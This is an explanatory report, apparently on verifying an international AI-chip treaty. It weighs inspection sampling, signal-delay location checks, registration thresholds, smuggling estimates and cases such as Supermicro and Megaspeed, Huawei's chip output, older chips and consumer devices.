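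Suppose 1% of all entries across 100 equal-sized data centres are false, and inspectors check 100 chips at each of three sites chosen at random. If the false entries are spread evenly across the sites, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding one. If all the false entries are at one site, the chance is 3%. In the second case, checking more chips at the same site adds almost nothing, because finding a false entry depends on choosing the right site.

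Choosing individual chips at random from the whole register solves this, wherever the false entries are. But inspectors would have to visit about 95 of the 100 sites to check 299 chips chosen this way. False entries can also be clustered inside a building. If an owner has left whole racks empty, checking one chip in each of 299 racks is far more likely to reveal it than checking all 72 chips in each of four racks.

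A sample of 299 chips from a register of 20 million has only a 1.5% chance of including any chip from a given site with 1,000 chips. Inspectors would need to sample small sites as a separate group, or an owner could enter false records for them with little risk of being caught.

An owner can also deceive inspectors by moving chips. Suppose a company declares ten equal sites but secretly uses the chips from one of them elsewhere. If inspectors visit one site at a time and announce each visit well in advance, the company can return the missing chips before the inspectors arrive. All ten sites would pass, even though the register is wrong whenever those chips are away.

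If visits were unannounced, inspectors who visited one of the ten sites would have a 10% chance of picking the one with missing chips, and inspectors who visited five at once would have a 50% chance. Visiting all ten at once would show that the chips were really missing, unless the company had enough warning to return them all. Even then, the company couldn't use those chips for secret work during the inspection, and cameras and seals could stop it from removing them again. The visits must all finish before anyone could move a truckload of servers from one site to another, but they don't have to start in the same minute.

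Inspectors who visit sites one after another can get a similar result by freezing all chip movements on the day of the count. They read identifiers at each site and use seals and cameras to confirm that nothing moved in the meantime. MIRI's draft already requires approval for every transfer, so moving a listed chip without approval would be a violation whatever its destination. The draft also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which would limit how much an owner could rearrange before they arrived.

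### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A chip could also help show where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

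maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Dallas within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away if the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel faster, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in empty space, which raises the limit to 600 kilometres. Either way, the chip isn't in Asia. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. If several servers in different places run this test, each one's limit gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

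The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables don't run straight and network equipment takes time to pass messages on. The chip also needs time to sign its answer, and 3 milliseconds of signing adds 300 kilometres to the limit unless the verifier knows the shortest time signing could take and subtracts it.

This makes signal delay much better for showing that a chip hasn't left the country than for confirming which building it is in. A chip in its declared data centre would give almost the same result as one in an unmarked warehouse across town. A state worried that a rival is hiding chips within the rival's own borders would therefore learn little from signal delay.

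The check depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If somebody extracted the key, another device near the server could answer while the real chip was on another continent. The verifier also has to trust the servers' clocks and recorded positions. The chip has to be switched on and connected, and one that doesn't reply may be hidden, broken or in a secure facility with no outside connection. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install any new software the method needs.

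According to Baker and colleagues, some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they also protect against hackers. But the researchers expect that cheats could get around verification based on such features until after much more research and testing, and some existing chips might need replacing.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governing chips remotely. They cited an estimate that systems able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be possible within months. Counting from then, the secure systems would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030, and building them into new chips or adding them to old ones would take more time. So in late 2026, a delay check could at best help inspectors decide which chips to look at first. If 97% of 20 million chips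 returned a plausible response, inspectors could start with the other 600,000.

### The 16-chip threshold

MIRI's draft would require registration of any cluster with more than 16 H100e, and governments would have to place these clusters in declared, monitored facilities. Smaller sets could stay where they were, as long as nobody linked them together or moved them to avoid the rules. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100e, but owners wouldn't have to register every loose chip.

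The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would set a lower cap, 10^23, on further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner just below the threshold could therefore do a little unapproved training but could not practically reach the banned level.

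One objection is that a limit of 16 chips is far too low to enforce. Two ordinary eight-chip servers are just within the limit, and a third would put a university department or a small company on the register. If the 2.4 million H100e in the long tail were all in three-server clusters, inspectors would have to find 100,000 clusters. Checking even the ones they knew about would leave them less time to look for much larger ones.

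Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold is "likely to be challenging". They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult. But they argue that a higher threshold would leave too much computing power unmonitored, and say it might even have to be lowered to eight. They argue that the burden on ordinary people would be small, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. Small organisations could move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

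The reply is sound if one accepts the limit on training. With a threshold of 1,000 H100e, an unregistered owner could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the threshold could be 1,600 H100e and an unregistered owner would still need two years to break the limit. People who think a threshold of 16 H100e is too low therefore disagree mainly with the limit of 10^24 FLOP.

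That limit is low by current standards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and GPT-4 used about 20 times the limit. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. They cite an estimate that the computing required for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep up, a threshold of 16 H100e would have to drop to about five after one year and about two after two years. This is one reason the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

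The draft still prohibits much more than a verifier could confirm. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100e. A hidden cluster of that size could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, more than 100 times the limit. To find smaller clusters, the draft relies heavily on domestic authorities working with inspectors, and a government that was hiding chips could undermine their search. The draft therefore adds whistleblower protections, intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one government can demand access to a site it finds suspicious in another country.

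## Smuggled and diverted chips

Owners can leave chips out of their declarations. The best evidence of how many chips are missing from the records comes from smuggling into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, so smugglers have to falsify or break the chain of records between the manufacturer and the real user, as a covert project would also need to do.

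The known cases follow a common pattern. A company outside China buys chips, usually already installed in servers, and claims to be the user. Middlemen then move some or all of the hardware into China, where dealers resell it. Moving chips away from their recorded buyer or location is called diversion.

Smuggling is an imperfect guide to what a government could hide. Most smugglers are businesses evading another country's rules, and a government hiding chips on its own territory would have far more resources. But smugglers have so far faced much weaker checks than a serious count would involve.

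### The estimate for 2024

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

The researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company, which buys large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers and sends some of them to China. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how many chips each one orders, so the researchers gave each unknown a range based on reported cases. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value from each range, calculates the total,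 and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The reported cases included one order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. These figures implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two dealers may be advertising the same chips.

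### Epoch AI's estimate through 2025

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China across 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated this quantity in two ways, from the chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and from the chips on sale inside. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave one of those supply chains and then reach a buyer in China.

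For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. Some allegations may be wrong, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Other smuggling has gone undetected. A rough calculation with Epoch AI's assumptions shows how the adjustments work:

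1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro shipments reached China. The midpoint is 106,000 H100e.
2. It assumes that anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. The midpoint is about 55,000. The smaller cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000.
3. It discounts the total because reports may be inaccurate. At its median of 80% accuracy, 153,000 remain.
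4. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light. Dividing 153,000 by 0.25 gives about 610,000.

Epoch AI's simulation, which uses the full ranges instead of midpoints, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the last step, which depends on the share of smuggling that has come to light. If that share were 80%, the rough total would be only 190,000, and if it were 10%, the total would be 1.5 million. Nobody can observe this detection rate directly, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier deals. It puts the top of its range for the detection rate at 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

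The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that year, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Some buyers bypass the dealers, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scales the total up accordingly. For example, if 75 dealers sold 2,000 chips each, dealers would account for 150,000 chips and the total would be about 183,000. The simulation gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

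Epoch AI then averaged the simulated totals from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments often state specific quantities. The combined range is narrower than either original range, and its lower end of 290,000 is above both of theirs. Narrowing the range this way is reasonable only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. For example, Supermicro's servers featured heavily in the Financial Times's reporting on Chinese dealers, and outsiders can't tell how many of them came from the shipments in the indictment. A verifier who wanted a cautious upper limit might therefore use the dealer estimate's 2.3 million instead of the combined estimate's 1.6 million.

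### Why the two studies differ

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is nearly five times the CNAS figure of 140,000, but Epoch AI counts H100e over two years, while CNAS counts chips over one. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's own comparison. It includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS work to 2025.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
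|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS | Uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the two-year ones, which is normal for lopsided distributions like these.)

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS model, with most of the rest being much slower A100s.

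Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025. By then, smugglers were moving Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, and Epoch AI had evidence that didn't exist when CNAS published in June 2025. This included the Supermicro indictment, reporting on Megaspeed's missing chips, and a Financial Times report that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. Nvidia couldn't sell even its slower H20 to Chinese customers in those months, which probably increased demand for smuggled chips.

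The three estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI based its model of the dealers largely on the CNAS work, and Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024. If CNAS was badly wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, the mistake probably affected all three.

### The share of the world's chips

World sales through the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100e, so the smuggled chips were about 3.3% of the world's stock by Epoch AI's median estimate and 8% by its upper estimate. A count accurate to within 1% would have left at most 200,000 H100e unaccounted for, and even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100e is above that.

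The rate of loss was also rising. If smugglers took 480,000 of the roughly 10 million H100e sold in 2025, they took nearly 5% of that year's new chips. That would be almost 50 times 0.1%, and a hidden stock can eventually grow even if only 0.1% of new chips are diverted.

If a single covert project had 660,000 H100e, it could do about 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year of 16-bit training, around 17 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which may be fair when smuggling is compared with Nvidia's sales.

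There is no sign that a single project has the smuggled chips. Dealers told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips at a time, so the chips are probably spread over many buyers. Smuggling also doesn't make the world total too low, because Nvidia received revenue for these chips. A factory ledger would list all of them, but the custody records would have the wrong owner and the wrong country.

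### Supermicro: papers, labels and visits

The largest case on Epoch AI's list involves servers built around Nvidia's chips by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports prosecutors' allegations that a company in Southeast Asia placed the orders and that its executives helped produce false documents for Supermicro. The sales records would then have shown an ordinary customer buying servers for its own use. When Supermicro's auditors wanted to check that the customer still had the servers, the defendants allegedly set up non-working copies in a rented warehouse and put serial-number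 labels on them. Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of the copies while one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment paid for by the customer.

According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say that a US Commerce Department inspector visited the same warehouse and saw the same copies, because the real servers had already gone to China.

If the allegations are true, sales documents, serial numbers and site visits all failed because the people who had diverted the servers supplied the documents, attached the labels and decided what the visitors saw. An inspector who insisted on switching on a server and trying to read its chips' electronic identifiers would have exposed these particular copies, because they didn't work. Surveillance cameras recorded people changing the labels, but the footage helped only afterwards, as evidence for the prosecutors.

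Suspicions about copied serial numbers predate this case. In late 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*, which summarises reporting by The Information. An unnamed person close to Supermicro said that smugglers copied the serial numbers of real servers onto other machines before inspections. OODA Loop, citing the same investigation, reported that five people involved in smuggling claimed to have evaded Supermicro's recent inspections. These claims come from anonymous sources, some of whom had reason to exaggerate.

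A duplicated number is easy to spot if both servers are in the same register. But the real server was in China, where foreign inspectors would not read its label, so they saw only the copy.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

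Sun's plea confirms that he helped to divert servers, but it does not prove Liaw's guilt or the full $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but Epoch AI notes that the only shipments they explicitly describe as arriving there were worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total. Bloomberg named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of the final customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify that report, and Alibaba told Reuters that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres.

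More cases have followed. By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Any chips in the newer cases that were shipped in 2024 or 2025 belong to the undetected part of Epoch AI's estimate.

### Megaspeed: 50,000 chips without a known location

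Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the difference of 50,000 chips amounts to roughly 111,000 H100 equivalents, since most of them seem to have been Blackwells.

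This is a small version of the subtraction used in a global count, and it has the same weakness. The missing chips may be in China, but they could also be in storage, at a site nobody catalogued, or with a legitimate buyer elsewhere in Asia. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 chips reached China. If all of them did, one company would account for more than half of the 200,000 H100e that a count accurate to 1% could miss.

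Megaspeed's import records and its inventory disagree, but nobody has publicly alleged that it showed inspectors fake hardware, as was alleged in the Supermicro case. There is no public record of what happened to the chips between import and inventory. Signed custody records could fill that gap. Grunewald and Fist similarly propose that companies notify the US government whenever they export, re-export or transfer ownership of a controlled chip.

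The US government has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. In June 2025, officials made a site visit with Singaporean police and interviewed its then chief executive, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. When the Commerce and Justice departments described the investigation in November 2026, they announced no charges and did not say how many chips the inspectors had found.

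A week later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that requires suppliers to obtain a licence (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department cited a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diversion. It did not say in the rule that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Business Standard, *Explained*).

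Governments in the region have not settled the question either. *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*, in The News International, reports that Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any of its hardware, and that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that it had. It also reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to list all its GPUs. The company hadn't published a total when it announced the review in November. A credible list with an electronic identifier for each chip could show how much of the gap is real.

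Nvidia doesn't seem to know where the chips are. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and wanted to "get to the bottom of this", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### How many could a count recover?

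Smuggled chips that are hidden from the United States may not be hidden from anyone in China. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal there, so a Chinese company that bought some has little reason to conceal them from its own government and may be running them in an ordinary commercial data centre.

There is some direct evidence of Blackwell hardware in China. Two Chinese companies installed it in a Shanghai data centre and listed it in loan documents, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. One of them used a rack of 72 chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The site has links to Megaspeed's founder, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there.

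The lender's filing included the serial number of the rack in Shanghai. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte then traced the rack to an earlier buyer in Malaysia, according to *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) by Radar Digital, a small news site. The other company had disclosed 32 servers with H200s at the site but not their serial numbers, so they were harder to trace.

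If China joined the count, inspectors might therefore find many of the smuggled chips. Suppose they had located every other chip in the world at the end of 2025. They would still have had to find 460,000 of the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate, or 70%, to leave no more than 1% of the world's stock unaccounted for. If 1.6 million had been smuggled, they would have had to find 1.4 million, or nearly 88%.

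The hardest condition to meet is that China's government would have to want a complete declaration. Smuggled chips are already missing from foreign records, which makes them a convenient supply for a covert project. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's AI computing power, so a declaration that covered only legal imports and domestic chips would leave out a large share. The government could also declare some of the smuggled chips and hide the rest. If it declared 600,000 H100e of them, the estimates of smuggling are far too rough to show whether that was nearly all of them or whether there were another million.

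Inspectors could do better by checking the chips in Chinese data centres against the factory ledger, regardless of which buyer the old sales records named. This would also expose copied serial numbers, because the original server and its copy would appear in the same register. It would work only if Nvidia and its suppliers shared their records and other countries took part, since a chip that inspectors hadn't found in China might be in a Malaysian warehouse.

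Owners and dealers would need protection too. A company that declares a smuggled server gives investigators a lead to its supplier, and it may fear losing a machine that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The United States would probably have to promise not to use the declarations to seize chips or prosecute the people who reported them. Even then, some chips would be hard to find. A buyer with 200 chips would be well above the 16-chip registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but someone who bought a single eight-chip server would not have to register it.

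## Chinese production, older chips and consumer hardware

Factory records at Nvidia and TSMC would include the smuggled chips, but they would be much less useful for counting chips from Chinese factories, chips that are several years old, and the graphics cards in gaming computers. Each of these groups could add several hundred thousand H100e to the total that inspectors can't account for.

### How many chips Huawei makes

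Huawei makes most of China's AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The chips are slower than Nvidia's H100, so 1.5 million of them amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship that year.

Analysts' figures are hard to compare, partly because some count dies and others count chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that Huawei plans to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That number is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips, but Huawei's current chips have two dies each, so 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 chips. The 1.6 million also includes dies Huawei already had in storage and relies on internal estimates of yield.

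The total computing power of the chips also depends on the mix of chip models. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 chips in 2025, of which 653,000 would be the 910C, its best model at the time. The research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. The first total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but by Epoch AI's figures a 910C is worth about 0.78 H100e and a 910B about 0.34, so the gap in H100e is 43%.

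For its newest chips Huawei depends mainly on dies from SMIC, and outsiders don't know SMIC's yield. Defects land more or less at random on a wafer, so a large die is more likely to have one. The simplest model is:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. On the same process, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of about 12%. The table applies the formula to the dies in two Ascend models.

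| Phone chip yield (137 mm²) | Ascend 910C die (665 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 23% |
| 70% | 18% | 35% |
| 80% | 34% | 52% |

Real yields are probably higher, because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Still, an analyst who put the phone chip's yield at 80% would estimate four times as many working 910C dies from the same wafers as one who put it at 60%. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main model for 2026, to improve yield.

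### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei also has dies from TSMC that export controls should have stopped it from getting. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. If every die had ended up in a working 910C, the dies would have made 1.45 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100e. Inspectors could get the exact number of dies from TSMC's records, where they would be listed under Sophgo's name, but only Huawei could show how many it has used.

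Some dies had probably not been made into finished chips by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate in one passage that the year's dies were enough for about 1.5 million chips, and in another that they were enough for 1.175 million. They expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 because it didn't have enough HBM. The leftover dies would be enough for another 370,000 to 700,000 chips, or roughly 300,000 to 400,000 H100e.

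Estimates of the remaining memory are just as sensitive to guesses. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China had stockpiled, or 10.4 million. It also assumes that a fifth of chip packages fail, which implies that Huawei's production through 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks and left 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If only a tenth of packages failed, the remaining stacks would be enough for 410,000, which is about 100,000 H100e more.

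A shortage of HBM also limits production less than analysts expected. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that Chinese memory would support only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.5 million chips is much higher, mainly because half of them are a model called the 950PR, which appears to use memory similar to that in phones and laptops. Its slower memory makes it worse for some work, but it has the same processor dies as the HBM version. An inspector who estimated Huawei's output by counting HBM stacks would miss these 750,000 chips.

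Unfinished chips are another large category, which a count of finished chips would miss. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar technology. If Huawei is making just over a million Ascend 950s a year, about 700,000 of them are in production at any time, or about 360,000 H100e.

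Huawei's competitors add to the uncertainty. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, more than four times its 2025 sales. Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are expanding too. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic computing power, so the others would add around 220,000 H100e in 2026.

Epoch AI says that at the extremes of its ranges, Huawei's output would reach 6% of Nvidia's in 2026. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100e, as expected, Huawei's output would be 1.4 million H100e, or 500,000 more than the central estimate. The world's stock will be about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026 if it grows 2.6-fold in the year, so an error of that size would be only 1% of the total. However, these chips matter most to the United States, because China's government would find them the easiest to hide.

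Estimates of all the computing power China can use are even vaguer. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, so it is not an estimate of the number of chips in China.

### What a secret chip factory would need

These estimates cover only factories that analysts know of, and a secret one could be quite small. To make 100,000 H100e a year, or about 200,000 Ascend 950s, a government would need about 10,000 wafers a year, or 830 a month, assuming the 35% die yield from the table and an 80% packaging yield. By comparison, Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026.

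A small factory still needs nearly every type of machine that a large one does, including lithography scanners to print the circuits and other machines to etch, coat and inspect the wafers. It also needs clean air, very pure chemicals, reliable power and a continuing supply of replacement parts. Finally, it needs engineers with experience of the process, who are scarce. SMIC has its best engineers working on yields at factories it has run for years.

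Equipment purchases are probably the easiest sign to spot. Huawei bought almost no chip-making equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Outsiders noticed, even though many of the companies involved were shells. But they can't tell from Huawei's spending where every machine is, and Patel and colleagues suspect that Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment.

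Inspectors could count scanners in much the same way as chips. The Dutch company ASML still sells China a scanner that can print 7-nanometre-class chips, and knows how many it has delivered. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own advanced scanners until after 2030, so until then a secret factory would probably need imported ones. Packaging machines are harder to track. Many of the machines that join stacked dies are outside US export controls, and one important maker, EV Group, is private and publishes no sales figures. SiCarrier, a toolmaker created by Huawei, is also copying foreign equipment.

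A government might divert wafers from SMIC instead of using a secret building, since 830 wafers a month is less than 1.5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Nobody outside SMIC could detect the diversion, because they don't know the yield to within ten percentage points. Inspectors inside the plant could detect it with the kind of audit described earlier, but they would also need access to memory plants. With HBM, 200,000 Ascend 950s would use about a million stacks, half of what Patel and colleagues expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce in 2026. The same number of 950PRs would use ordinary memory, which CXMT makes in far larger quantities.

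Each 1% of SMIC's wafers that inspectors couldn't account for would add roughly 70,000 H100e a year to the possible hidden stock. If China kept inspectors out of its plants altogether, other governments' figures would be little better than the analysts' estimates.

### Old chips

Old chips are less of a problem than you might expect from how many there are, because the world's stock of computing power has grown so quickly. If it grows 3.3-fold in a year, the stock a year ago was 1 ÷ 3.3, or 30% of today's, and the other 70% comes from chips added since then. The table shows this for both growth rates given earlier, assuming steady growth and no retired chips.

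| Age | Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | Stock grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 70% | 62% |
| 1–2 years | 21% | 24% |
| 2–3 years | 6% | 9% |
| Over 3 years | 3% | 6% |

Nvidia's sales figures suggest an even smaller share for the oldest chips, because its sales rose unusually fast in 2023. Its revenue from data-centre computing was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100, Nvidia's main AI chip in that period, at $10,000 to $15,000. If nearly all the revenue came from A100s, Nvidia sold about 900,000 of them. That is a lot of chips to find, but they amount to less than 300,000 H100e, or about 1.4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

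Records of other old chips are worse. Estimates of Amazon's 2024 production of its older AI chips range from 200,000 to a million. Each chip equals only about 0.2 H100e, so the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about 160,000 H100e. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures start in 2022 and leave out earlier chips, as well as the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip from 2023.

Epoch AI's range of 3 to 6 years for how long chips last is an assumption about typical lifespans, not a measured failure rate. An A100 from mid-2022 could stop working anytime from mid-2025 to mid-2028, so at the end of 2026 anywhere from none to all of the 900,000 could still be running. Without proof that chips have been scrapped, a verifier would have to assume that all of them are still running. That adds about half a percent to the uncertainty in a stock of 52 million H100e, but less than 3% of the 900,000 would be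 enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

Resale makes old chips harder to find. A large cloud company with good records may replace its A100s and sell the old ones to dozens of smaller firms whose records are poor. Inspectors should therefore try to reach the large owners before they sell.

The age table also depends on continued growth. If governments agreed to halt AI chip production, no chips would be under a year old twelve months later, and the whole stock would be in the oldest group after three years. Tens of millions of chips would start to wear out, and every undocumented loss would leave another gap in the count. Records of scrapped chips matter little while the stock is growing quickly, but they would become essential if an agreement stopped that growth.

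### Phones and home computers

Phones and home computers contain far more processors than the world's data centres do, but they have too little memory and their connections are too slow for large training runs.

During training, software commonly stores about 16 bytes for each of a model's weights, including the weight itself and the information needed to adjust it. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes of memory. That would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, about 670 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, or about 2,700 phones that could each spare 6 gigabytes. Splitting the model into more pieces increases the amount of data the devices have to send to each other.

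Suppose each device has to send 20 gigabytes at every step, the size of the updates for a much smaller model with 10 billion weights. Inside one of Nvidia's current racks, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second, according to Epoch AI, so sending the updates takes about a fiftieth of a second. Between racks it takes a fifth of a second. Over a home internet connection with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, it takes 27 minutes. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would spend five years just sending updates. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, but they would have to cut the data sent by a very large factor to match the times within a data center.

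In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and argues that even China's government couldn't enlist that many in secret. We can test the estimate by assuming that there are 7 billion of these devices, with an average peak speed of 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and that the run lasts a year and uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which may be as much as the largest models of 2026 used.

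| Utilisation | Devices needed | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in a data centre | 52 million | 0.7% |
| 4% | 520 million | 7% |
| 0.4% | 5.2 billion | 74% |

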